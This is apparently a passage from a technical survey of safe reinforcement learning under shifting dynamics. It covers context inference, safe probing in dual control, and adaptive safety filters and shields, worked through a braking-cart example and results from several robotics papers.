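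Let $\hat p$ be the estimated dynamics, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action, the true and estimated next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Discounted future cost lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so one step of error can shift its expected value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The errors of successive steps count with weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3,\dots$, which sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

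$$\big|J_c(\pi,p)-J_c(\pi,\hat p)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the cost can differ by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. A designer with a budget of 2 could plan for 1.1 and be sure of meeting the budget, provided $\varepsilon$ really is 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same error, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which barely restricts the cost.

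Unlike the bound of As and colleagues, this one does not require the cost to vary smoothly between neighbouring states. However, total variation can be large even when two models predict nearly the same next state. If the cart moves without any randomness, frictions of 0.46 and 0.45 lead to slightly different next states, so the total variation distance between the two predictions is 1, the largest possible. The bound is most useful when there is enough noise to make the distributions of next states overlap.

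### Experiments under changed physics

An early method built for safe adaptation was CARL, from Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. CARL does not estimate the context explicitly. It trains an ensemble of networks on varied simulated environments to predict the next state and the chance of a catastrophe, without giving them the context. In a new environment, it scores each candidate sequence of actions $A$ by

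$$R(A)-\lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward and $g(A)$ adds up, over the steps, the share of networks that predict a catastrophe. The spread of predictions serves as a rough belief. CARL also keeps training the ensemble on data from the new environment, so the weights of its model do change.

Zhang and colleagues gave each method 10 adaptation episodes in most tasks and averaged over 10 random seeds. The results depended on how far the new environment lay from the training range:

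- **Driving.** Training used car widths from 0.05 to 0.10. At 0.20, CARL was the only method to complete the turn, while the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. A wider car also reaches the edge sooner, so this test changed the cost function as well as the handling.
- **Pole balancing.** Training used pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. Inside that range, caution slightly lowered the reward. At 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode, and CARL only delayed the fall.
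- **A simulated cheetah with a disabled front foot.** CARL earned a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes, against about 1,200 for the same kind of model without caution.

The cheetah result did not hold up in a later comparison. When Luo and colleagues ran CARL on an adapted version of that task, it made little progress, which they suspected was due to its planning algorithm. They attributed its low violation count to this lack of progress.

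*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) infers a context. It splits the dynamics into a fixed model, trained in a simulator, and a correction that an encoder infers from the current episode's transitions. The planner heavily penalises any plan that looks unsafe under either the corrected model or the fixed one, which protects the system while the correction is still poor. Because unsafe transitions are rare in the data, the method prioritises them when assembling training batches, which improved predictions in unsafe regions without making them worse elsewhere.

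They tested the method on swinging up a pole, with the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass redrawn for every episode, and on a simulated arm that feeds a patient whose head moves unpredictably. They measured the violation rate as the share of time steps, not episodes, in violation. Over 10 seeds, the method had higher returns and fewer violations than a meta-learned model that adapts by gradient updates. Checking plans against the fixed model reduced violations considerably and lowered reward only slightly. After training, the remaining violations in the pole task clustered at the corners of the parameter range, where the dynamics differed most from those of the fixed model.

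*Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the more basic problem of a simulator whose transitions are wrong. Methods that assume the simulator's transitions match the real ones are reliable only where they do match, and that region may contain no safe behaviour. The paper's approach drops this assumption to enlarge the region where the simulator can be trusted.

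Recent work gives some idea of how much inference contributes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, simulated cars merging onto a motorway while traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers changed between episodes. An encoder infers the context from the opening moments of each episode. With a 30% chance of a change before each episode, three seeds and two learning algorithms gave these average collision rates:

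| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint that depends on the inferred context | 2.74% |
| The same, with a forecast of later contexts | 2.03% |
| The same, with a calibrated margin for error in the forecast | 0.21% |

Inference cut collisions by more than half compared with a fixed constraint, and allowing for forecast error cut them by a further factor of ten. The exact size of the second reduction is uncertain because the full method's aggregate collision rate for the same road layout is 1.88%, which is higher than its rate in any single setting in the detailed results.

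Li and colleagues tested their belief-based method on a simulated cheetah with a speed limit and reported near-zero violations over three seeds. PEARL with a Lagrange multiplier had fewer violations than plain PEARL, but the number was not close to zero. The tasks differed in the direction or speed that earned reward, while the physics stayed the same, so these results are evidence about inferring goals rather than new dynamics.

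### Contexts that look alike until the dangerous action

While the cart coasts, a slippery floor and a grippy one produce the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.1 however far the cart rolls. Gentle braking might reveal the friction, but it would not reveal worn brakes that respond normally to light use and fail under full force. Only braking at full force would reveal that fault, and doing so is dangerous.

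Neither more data of the same kind nor a better encoder can help distinguish the two contexts. The controller can either act cautiously enough for both or choose some actions to help reveal which context it is in.

### Contexts outside the training range

A belief can also be confident and wrong. Suppose the floor is icy, with a friction of 0.1, but the cart still considers only 0.6 and 0.3. Full braking now slows it at about 1 m/s². After three such readings, its belief in a friction of 0.3 is above 0.99, because 0.3 fits them much better than 0.6. The cart then starts braking about 1.5 m before the line, but it needs 4.6 m to stop. The belief only measures how likely each listed context is relative to the others, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong.

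A separate check on prediction error would catch this eventually. With the cart's noisy sensor, the average of ten readings would lie about three standard errors from what a friction of 0.3 predicts. By then the cart would have overrun ten times, twice its budget. *SafeAPT* (2022), a method for transferring policies from simulation to robots, avoids the problem by assuming that the real parameters lie in a known set, so its safety depends on whether the chosen set contains them.

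Even a correct estimate may not help outside the training range. When Yu and colleagues tested parameters beyond that range, their policy did better with the estimator's output than with the true values. One likely explanation is that the estimator tends to return values similar to those used in training, for which the policy has learned sensible behaviour.

### Changes in mid-episode

If the friction drops during an episode, the earlier readings become misleading. Suppose the cart makes 20 stops on a grippy floor, with readings of 5.88, before someone spills water and the readings fall to 3.5. The number of overruns before low friction becomes the likelier hypothesis depends on how the cart treats its old data:

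| Treatment of old readings | Overruns |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 36 |
| Keep only the last ten | 8 |
| Keep them all, but allow a 1% chance of a drop in friction before each stop | 6 |
| Discard them at the moment of the change | 4 |

Only the last option stays within the budget of 5, and it requires knowing when the change happened. A shorter window discards old readings sooner but causes more false alarms. On a floor that stays grippy, a window of four readings wrongly favours low friction about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a window of ten. A false alarm only delays the cart, so a short window suits it well. A short window would be less suitable for a machine whose response to an alarm is risky, such as an emergency stop in traffic.

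Most of the methods above are built for contexts that stay constant within an episode. PEARL's product of normal distributions ignores order, so a transition from before the spill counts as much as one from after it. Chen and colleagues clear the encoder's data at the start of each episode, which works if the dynamics change only then. Tomashevskiy's encoder reads the opening of an episode and keeps the result to the end, so it would miss the spill. The short window used by Yu and colleagues copes better, and they report that their controller handles sudden changes. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) detects changes of context within the episode and gives the dynamics model a label for the current one, although detection still requires some transitions from after the change.

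## Probing the new dynamics at the risk of violations

Since the cart cannot learn about friction by coasting, it may have to probe the floor, which means choosing an action partly to learn about the dynamics. Some probes take only a little time, but others risk causing the violation that the information would help prevent.

### Steering and learning with the same action

The Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum founded dual control theory in 1960 on the observation that an action both steers a system and produces data about how it responds. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, describe the problem as a balance between achieving the control objective and actively reducing uncertainty. Only uncertainty about learnable quantities, such as friction, is relevant here, because collecting data cannot remove random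 disturbances.

Suppose the cart's sensor is accurate enough for one hard brake to show whether the friction is 0.6 or 0.3. The cart brakes fully for 0.2 seconds while it is still 5 m from the line. Its speed falls from 3 m/s to 1.8 m/s on the grippy floor and to 2.4 m/s on the slippery one. It still has room to stop on either floor, so the only downside is lost time, with no risk of an overrun. If the cart then regains its speed at 1 m/s², the probe delays it by 0.27 seconds on the grippy floor and 0.08 seconds on the slippery one.

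A certainty-equivalent controller never probes deliberately, because it acts as if its current estimate were exactly true. This keeps planning simple, since it plans with only one model. It can still update the estimate from whatever data arrive, but it may settle into behaviour that produces no useful data. Suppose the designer makes the cart brake gently, at 1 m/s², on any floor it estimates to be slippery, so that its load does not slide. A spill then dries, but the friction estimate is still 0.3. Under gentle braking the cart moves the same way on wet and dry floors, so the estimate never changes. Each stop takes about 1.2 seconds longer than necessary for as long as the cart runs, although a single 0.27-second probe would correct the estimate.

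If the estimate is instead too high, at 0.6 on a slippery floor, the cart brakes 1 m from the line, overruns it and so collects the evidence needed to correct the estimate. Certainty equivalence therefore corrects the cart's overconfident estimates through violations but leaves its overcautious ones in place.

### When every informative action is risky

Now take away the safe place to brake. A conveyor releases the cart onto the floor 1 m before the line, already moving at 3 m/s, and the cart can only accept or refuse each release. It stops in time on the grippy floor and overruns on the slippery one. With a prior probability of 0.1 that the floor is slippery, three strategies for an episode of 100 releases compare as follows:

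| Strategy | Probability of any overrun | Expected overruns | Expected successful stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept one, and continue only if the cart stops in time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Accept every release | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

Learning from the first release cuts the expected overruns from 10 to 0.1, but no strategy that accepts any work can reduce the probability of an overrun below 0.1, because the first release is also the first measurement. Mixing in an untested policy gradually would delay the risk without removing it. Only another source of information, such as a separate instrument that measures the floor, could lower the probability of an overrun further.

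Whether the probe is acceptable depends on the constraint. The second strategy causes at most one overrun, so it stays within the cart's budget of 5 on either floor and counts as safe exploration. If the constraint allows no overruns, the cart must refuse every release and never learns whether it could have done the job.

### Planning over the state and the belief

The exact solution to dual control treats the belief as part of the state. Li and colleagues call the pair $s=(x,b)$ of physical state and belief the information state, and it contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision. If reward is the only concern, the best achievable value satisfies

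$$V(x,b)=\max_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma V(x',b')\;\big|\;x,b,u\,\big],$$

where $u$ is the action and $b'$ is the belief after the next observation. The action affects both $x'$ and $b'$, so the equation accounts for steering and learning together. It needs no separate bonus for information. A probe scores well if the sharper belief is likely to improve later decisions by more than the probe costs. With a constraint, the planner also has to track the expected cost from each information state.

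Solving this equation is rarely practical. Suppose a planner rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1. There are then 11 possible beliefs over two friction values, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty, and the planner needs a value for each belief in every physical state. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma et al., 2020) calls simultaneous exploration and exploitation computationally intractable, and therefore separates them into phases.

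### Learning the probability of staying safe

Li and colleagues keep the idea of planning over beliefs but use neural networks to approximate the solution. Their safety value is the probability of never violating the constraint, starting from a given information state and action. Let $g(s)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The best achievable safety value then satisfies the Bellman equation

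$$Q^*(s,u)=g(s)\sum_{o}O(o\mid s,u)\,V^*(s'_o),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_u Q^*(s,u),$$

where $O(o\mid s,u)$ is the probability of observing $o$ next, averaged over the belief, and $s'_o$ is the information state that follows. For the cart on the conveyor, $Q^*$ is 1 for refusing and 0.9 for accepting.

The safety value favours a probe only if the information can raise the probability of staying safe. A cart with plenty of room can brake early on every floor, so its safety value is 1 whether or not it learns the friction, and the only possible benefit of probing is a higher reward.

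Repeated updates with this equation may not converge to the right answer. For example, $Q=0$ everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$Q(s,u)=(1-\gamma_h)\,g(s)+\gamma_h\,g(s)\sum_o O(o\mid s,u)\,V(s'_o).$$

They prove that this version has a unique solution and that repeated updates converge to it. The solution is the probability that the episode ends before a violation occurs, if the episode has probability $1-\gamma_h$ of ending after each step. The discount makes distant violations count for less. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, a state from which a violation is certain in 200 steps still has a value of 0.87, compared with 0.18 when $\gamma_h=0.999$.

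The practical algorithm uses an encoder in place of the exact belief and trains it on errors in predicted safety as well as predicted reward. A task actor network proposes actions that earn reward, and a safety actor network proposes actions that maximise the safety value. If the estimated safety of the task actor's action falls below a threshold just under 1, the algorithm uses the safety actor's action instead, even if that action is also below the threshold.

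Like PEARL, the algorithm uses a single sampled latent vector at a time, but it draws a new one at each step. The safety check can therefore miss a danger that exists only in contexts the sample does not represent.

The cheetah results in the previous section come from two benchmarks. One has two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with a speed limit of 6. The other has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with a target speed between 0 and 3, and a speed limit of 1.5. When the target speed was below the limit, the new algorithm performed about as well as PEARL. When the target was above the limit, it gave up reward to stay within the limit.

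However, the physics and the speed limit are the same across all tasks in each benchmark. A cheetah that can stay below 1.5 in one task can do so in all of them, so its belief about the task does not affect the true safety value. These experiments therefore do not test the paper's main idea, that the same physical state can be safe under one belief and dangerous under another.

### Exploring with a guaranteed way back

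Other methods use a simpler measure than the value of information, such as the model's uncertainty along a path, and concentrate on keeping that path safe.

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, introduced one such method, Info-SNOC. It starts with data from a policy already known to be safe and fits a probabilistic model to the unknown part of the dynamics. It then plans a trajectory that minimises, in total over time,

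$$(1-\rho)\,J_{\text{effort}}-\rho\sum_i\sigma_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the model's uncertainty about component $i$ of the unknown dynamics. A larger $\rho$ steers the robot towards less familiar situations. A feedback controller with a safety filter follows the plan and collects data for the next round.

At every moment, the planned state must be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The planner enforces this for every distribution with the predicted mean and variance, so it must keep the predicted mean at least $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations from each straight boundary. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ this margin is 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 if the distribution is known to be normal. Nakka and colleagues prove that execution is safe and that uncertainty falls from one round to the next, assuming that the dynamics vary smoothly, initial safe data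 exist and the planning problem has a solution. On a planar spacecraft robot, Info-SNOC ensured safety more often than a planner that used deterministic trajectory optimisation.

Lew and colleagues criticize Info-SNOC for representing fixed unknown parameters as Brownian motion, which amounts to drawing an independent error at every instant. A robot that misjudges its mass makes the same error at each step, so the errors accumulate. If the error at each step has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 100 cm when the error is the same every time, but only 10 cm when the errors are independent. A planner that assumes independence could therefore approve a path with far too small a safety margin.

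Limiting the risk at each moment also does not limit the risk over the whole path, which matters when nobody knows how long the task will take. Lew and colleagues instead require all constraints to hold at all times jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their method works as follows:

1. Maintain a set of models that, with high probability, always contains the true dynamics.
2. Look for a path to the goal that is safe under every model in the set, and follow it if one exists.
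3. Otherwise, follow the most informative path that is safe under every model and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe.
4. Use the new data to update the set, then return to step 2.

They prove that the robot meets the joint constraint and can always plan another safe exploration. It also reaches the goal if a safe path eventually becomes available. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring safely near its starting region.

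The proof requires three assumptions. The robot must start in a region where a known controller keeps it safe under all possible dynamics. The cart on the conveyor has no such region. The model, a neural network trained beforehand on related systems, must be able to represent the true dynamics exactly when only its last layer is adjusted. The initial uncertainty must be wide enough to cover the true system with high probability.

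Lew and colleagues ran 250 simulations of a free-flying robot attached to a payload of unknown mass, inertia and centre of mass. With $\delta=0.1$, the theory promises success in at least 90% of runs, where success means reaching the goal without violating any constraint. These were the results:

| Method | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Explore first, with the trained network | 93.2% | 90.0% |
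| Explore first, with generic random features | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Go straight to the goal using the average model | 19.6% | 37.2% |

The last method is close to certainty equivalence, since it ignores uncertainty about the parameters and allows only for random disturbances. In the low-noise runs it hit an obstacle about 60% of the time. It also executed one plan without learning along the way, so the comparison supports learning before acting but does not show how well a controller that learns while acting would have done. Lew and colleagues attribute the poor results with generic features to substantial violations of the assumption that the model can represent the dynamics. Their planner also estimates the reachable states from a finite number of samples, with no guarantee of covering them all, and they suspect that this approximation caused most of the failures at low noise.

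The method also worked on a real robot of about 16 kg, which floats on a granite table and moves by firing gas thrusters. The robot first applied almost no force, which revealed the tilt of the table. A strong push at that stage could have violated a constraint because the robot's inertia was still uncertain. Two explorations with larger forces then revealed the inertia, and the robot reached the goal without a violation. A version that planned with the average model collided with obstacles.

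### Approving one probe at a time

The gatekeeper framework of Naveed and colleagues allows probes during the task. At each planning time, it computes a backup trajectory that is safe for every parameter value still considered possible. It also generates informative detours of various lengths that rejoin the backup. It accepts a detour only if the detour is safe under all remaining parameter values and disturbances and keeps the total mission cost below a cap. Mission cost measures quantities such as control effort and distance from the goal, so the cap limits lost performance, while a separate safety constraint allows no violations.

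Among the detours that pass, the framework chooses the one with the highest score $e^{-\lambda T}\Delta w$, where $T$ is the length of the detour, $\Delta w$ is the predicted reduction in the range of possible parameter values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score favors short detours. If none passes, the robot stays on the backup. After each stretch, the framework discards parameter values that are inconsistent with the measurements.

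Naveed and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and within the cap under fairly demanding assumptions. The parameters must lie in a known range and enter the equations linearly, disturbances must be bounded, and the controller must observe the full state perfectly. The first backup must already meet the cap, and narrowing the parameter range must never increase the backup's total of the capped quantity.

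They tested the framework on two simulated quadrotors with unknown air drag, capping the mission cost at 110% of the baseline, which was the cost of flying without learning. With one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second detour helped narrow its range by 88%, and the mission cost fell to 82.5% of the baseline. With two unknown coefficients, the ranges narrowed by 34% and 88.8%, and the cost fell to 81.3%. The second flight was in a narrow corridor where many detours failed the safety check, which limited what the quadrotor could learn about the first coefficient.

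*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, Dual-gatekeeper. Its cap applies only to the predicted extra cost of exploration. The real extra cost could be higher, because it depends on the unknown parameters and disturbances.

The paper also presents a version for problems where no backup is safe by construction, and tests it on a simulated racing car with unknown tyre friction. Before approving a manoeuvre, the planner simulates it 1,000 times with friction values drawn uniformly from the remaining range. It approves the manoeuvre if a statistical upper bound on the failure probability is below a set tolerance. This guarantee applies to each planning step separately, so it does not bound the risk over a whole lap. The planner also checks the constraints only at the simulation's discrete time points.

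Naveed, Singh and colleagues tested different tolerances at a friction of 0.45, the lowest value the planner considered possible. With a tolerance of 1%, the car completed the eight-second test without a violation. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, it exceeded the limit on tyre force. The manoeuvres selected in those two tests had failed in 22 and 66 of the 1,000 simulations. The guarantee allows some failures, so these outcomes are compatible with it, but there may be a more specific explanation. The simulations average over a range of friction values, while the real car has only one. A manoeuvre that fails mainly on the slipperiest surfaces can have a low average failure rate and still be very likely to fail when the car is on one of them.

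Both gatekeeper papers treat the unknown parameters as constant, which is a limitation for a robot whose environment keeps changing. In the successor, the range of possible values can only shrink. During the race it shrank by 99.95%, from a width of 0.6 to about 0.0003. If rain then lowered the friction by 0.01, the true value would be outside the range, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The framework would need to detect the change and widen the range again.

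### Deliberate probing or learning in passing

Designers disagree about whether a controller should probe deliberately or update its model only from data that the task produces anyway. The second approach requires no detours and adds no risk beyond that of the task. Naveed, Singh and colleagues justify probing on the grounds that ordinary trajectories may not be informative enough. They compared the two approaches with a third, which adds a fixed bonus for information to the planner's objective. The table gives arrival times for three drone flights and the lap time for the car, in seconds.

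| Method | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Learning in passing | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Fixed bonus for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the new dynamics, even without deliberate probes. This passive learning cut the lap time by 69%, and adding approved probes cut it by less than another 1%. In the flights, probing cut the time by a further 1% to 8%. Naveed, Singh and colleagues give one time per scenario with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

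The fixed bonus was slower than learning in passing in all four cases. With the bonus, the car spent 71 seconds of the lap on informative driving and narrowed the friction range by 99.97%. With Dual-gatekeeper, it spent 10.5 seconds and narrowed the range by 99.95%. The bonus kept rewarding extra precision that was of little use, so a controller that probes also needs a rule for when to stop.

A race car can learn about friction without special probes because driving near the limits of its grip constantly produces data. A cart that brakes fully at every stop can do the same. It can start braking 1.53 m before the line, which is safe on both floors, and its first ordinary stop provides as much information as a probe would. A cart that normally brakes gently learns nothing about friction from its stops, so the benefit of a probe outweighs its drawbacks almost immediately.

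Deliberate probing is also necessary when the robot needs better information before it can begin the task safely. Lew and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Their robot could not plan a safe path to the goal at first, so it could not learn from ordinary operation. Probing was practical because the robot could explore near its starting region and return.

The value of a probe also depends on how long the information remains useful. If the floor stays the same for 100 stops, a single 0.27-second probe saves the gently braking cart about two minutes. If the floor changes before every stop, each probe still saves about a second, but the cart must probe every time. Frequent changes are much more serious when the probe itself risks a violation. The cart on the conveyor has a 10% chance of an overrun each time it tests an unfamiliar floor, so after ten independent changes the chance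 of at least one overrun is about 65%.

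## Safety filters that are updated during deployment

The planners in the previous section check a probe before the robot carries it out. A safety filter applies a similar check to every action. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes it as a component that monitors another module's actions and steps in only to prevent a failure. At each step, the filter predicts the outcome of the proposed action and checks it against a safety condition. If the action fails, the filter replaces it, often with the most similar action that passes. A designer can adapt the filter to new dynamics without retraining the policy.

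### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a safety margin, which is zero or more only where the system can still stay safe. The filter permits an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of the margin, so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative.

For the cart, $h$ can be the distance to the line minus the stopping distance. Full braking reduces both distances by the same amount and leaves $h$ unchanged, so it always passes the filter as long as $h$ is not negative. Suppose $\eta=0.5$, the filter checks every 0.1 seconds, and the cart is moving at 3 m/s on the grippy floor, 1.2 m from the line. Its stopping distance is 0.77 m, so $h$ is 1.2 − 0.77 = 0.43 m. Coasting for one more step would reduce $h$ to 0.13 m, below the required 0.22 m. The filter replaces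 coasting with the gentlest braking that passes, about 1.5 m/s².

### A filter that assumes the old friction

Suppose the floor is slippery, with a friction of 0.3, but the filter still uses 0.6. When the cart is 1.8 m from the line, the filter calculates a margin of 1.03 m and lets it coast. The real margin is 0.27 m, and 0.1 seconds of coasting reduces it to −0.03 m, so the cart can no longer stop before the line. The filter first intervenes at 1.2 m, when the cart needs 1.53 m to stop. With the correct friction, the same filter would have intervened at 2.1 m, early enough to prevent the overrun.

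*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a long list of candidate models. At each step, it scores every model by its prediction errors over the last few transitions, then requires the barrier condition to hold under every model whose score is within a set tolerance of the best. With zero tolerance, the condition only has to hold under the best-fitting model, and increasing the tolerance adds more models, up to the whole list.

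AL-Sunni and colleagues flew a small quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The quadrotor crossed the safety limit in six of eight flights when its filter used a fixed model, and in none of eight when the filter chose among 250,000 candidate wind forces. They also simulated abrupt wind reversals and an unknown load that raised the mass by 30%. From 26 starting points, the quadrotor always reached the goal safely with their filter, compared with 62% to 88% of runs with three other adaptive filters. Those three did not model how the load changes the effect of thrust, which may explain part of the gap. With a filter designed for the worst case, the quadrotor never hit an obstacle, but only because it left the arena and did not return.

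### Margins from past prediction errors

A filter can also allow for errors in its model. Conformal prediction sets the allowance from the errors the model has already made. Given $t$ past errors, sort them and take the $q$-th smallest, where

$$q=\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the next error will be no larger than this value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

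Suppose the cart has recorded the absolute error in its predicted stopping distance for each of 19 stops. For $\delta=0.1$, $q$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 6 cm and the model predicts a stopping distance of 77 cm, the conformal prediction interval runs from 71 to 83 cm. Braking 83 cm before the line should then be enough at least 90% of the time.

### Adaptive Shielding

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine a conformal margin with a model that adapts to hidden parameters. The model is a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned basis functions:

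$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks, trained in advance on many environments and then fixed. In a new environment, the method only fits the weights $b_i$ by least squares on recent transitions. For example, a single function that always returns 9.8 m/s² would be enough to predict the cart's deceleration under full braking, and its weight would be the friction coefficient. If the measured decelerations average 2.94 m/s², the weight is 0.3. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it adapts along with the filter. When the physics fell outside the training range, the predictions were about as accurate as those of networks that received the true parameters.

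Kwon and colleagues also train the policy to propose safer actions. They add $\alpha\,Q_{\text{safe}}$ to the expected future reward of each action, where

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=-\,\frac{\int_{x\text{ near }a}\pi(x\mid s)\,Q_C(s,x)\,dx}{V_C(s)+\epsilon}.$$

$Q_C$ is the expected future cost after a given action, $V_C$ is its average over the policy's actions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The fraction is the share of the policy's expected future cost that comes from actions similar to $a$. It stays between 0 and 1 whatever the units of cost, which makes the weight $\alpha$ easier to set.

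However, the term can penalise a rare, high-cost action about as much as a common, low-cost one. Suppose the policy takes one action with probability 0.9 at an expected cost of 10, and a very different one with probability 0.1 at a cost of 90. Each contributes 9 to the average cost of 18, so both receive a penalty of about one half. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the term can favour rarely tried actions, and treat this as a form of exploration.

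During deployment, their filter, which they call a shield, works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, let the policy's action through without a full check.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Subtract twice the conformal margin from each predicted clearance, to allow for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
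4. Pick at random among the best of the actions that still have positive clearance. If there are none, take the action with the highest score.

A predicted clearance of 8 cm passes with 2 cm to spare when the margin is 3 cm, but fails when the margin is 5 cm.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. They set $\delta$ to 0.02, so even if a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. Without a shield, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), a Lagrangian method they used for comparison, had a violation rate below 2% in five of eight training environments, so the theorem does not guarantee that adding a shield would reduce violations in those five.

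The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied from episode to episode between 0.3 and 1.7 times their usual values. The tests used values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times the usual, and most tasks had extra hazards. Over three seeds, the shield and the training objective together came close to the best trade-off between reward and violations on every task, even though the rival methods received the true parameters.

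The results within the training range are less consistent. With 50 sampled actions, the combined method had a lower violation rate than RCPO in seven of the eight environments, but with 20 it did so in only two. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of samples and mainly blame prediction errors, which can make an unsafe action look safe. The shield made episodes take 5% to 45% longer and required a full check on 7% to 29% of steps.

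### SafeDPA on a real car

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* presents SafeDPA, a method that puts a barrier-function filter on a real machine. SafeDPA does most of its learning in a simulator, where it trains a dynamics model, a policy and a network that infers the context from recent states and actions. It then fine-tunes the dynamics model and the context network on a small set of real data, leaving the policy unchanged. During deployment, only the context estimate changes.

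The model has the form $f(s,z)+g(s,z)\,a$, where $z$ is the inferred context, so the predicted next state is linear in the action. With a linear barrier function, the filter can quickly find the closest action that satisfies

$$h(\hat s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(s_t)+\epsilon.$$

The margin $\epsilon$ has to exceed the largest possible effect of errors in the model and the context. If it does, the real $h$ also satisfies the barrier condition. The paper's theorem subtracts $\epsilon$, which would loosen the test, but the argument requires adding it, as the filter does. Estimating the worst error of a neural network is hard, as the paper acknowledges, so in practice $\epsilon$ has to come from measured errors.

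They tested SafeDPA on a one-tenth-scale car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The real data came from driving in circles on open ground with nothing attached, and amounted to 0.1% of the simulated data. In the tests, the car sometimes dragged a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which it had encountered before. The comparison method, RMA-P, also infers a context but relies on a penalty for collisions during training instead of a filter. The safety rates were:

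| Method | Box | Chair | Nothing attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| SafeDPA without real data | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| RMA-P | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SafeDPA's safety rate was about 2.6 times that of RMA-P, averaged over the three conditions. Adjusting the model with real data made its predictions of real trajectories roughly ten times as accurate. Yet SafeDPA's safety rate was lowest for the bare car, the only condition that matched the real data. A quarter of those runs were unsafe, so the margin did not cover all the errors.

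### Turning a budget into a limit on each action

Barrier functions and clearances suit constraints that must hold at every step. A budget for a whole episode instead leaves open how much cost each action may incur. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. In this method, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, the limit at step $t$ is

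$$\tau_t=\frac{d-C_t}{T-t}\;g_t,\qquad 0<g_t\le1,$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far and $g_t$ tightens the limit in risky conditions, such as dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action's estimated cost exceeds $\tau_t$, a fallback action replaces it.

For the cart, with a budget of 5 overruns in 100 stops and $g_t=1$, the limit starts at 0.05 per stop. After three overruns in the first 20 stops, it falls to 2/80, or 0.025. If the first 50 stops had no overruns, it would rise to 0.1. Each action can use at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total can't exceed the budget as long as the estimated costs are correct and an acceptable fallback always exists.

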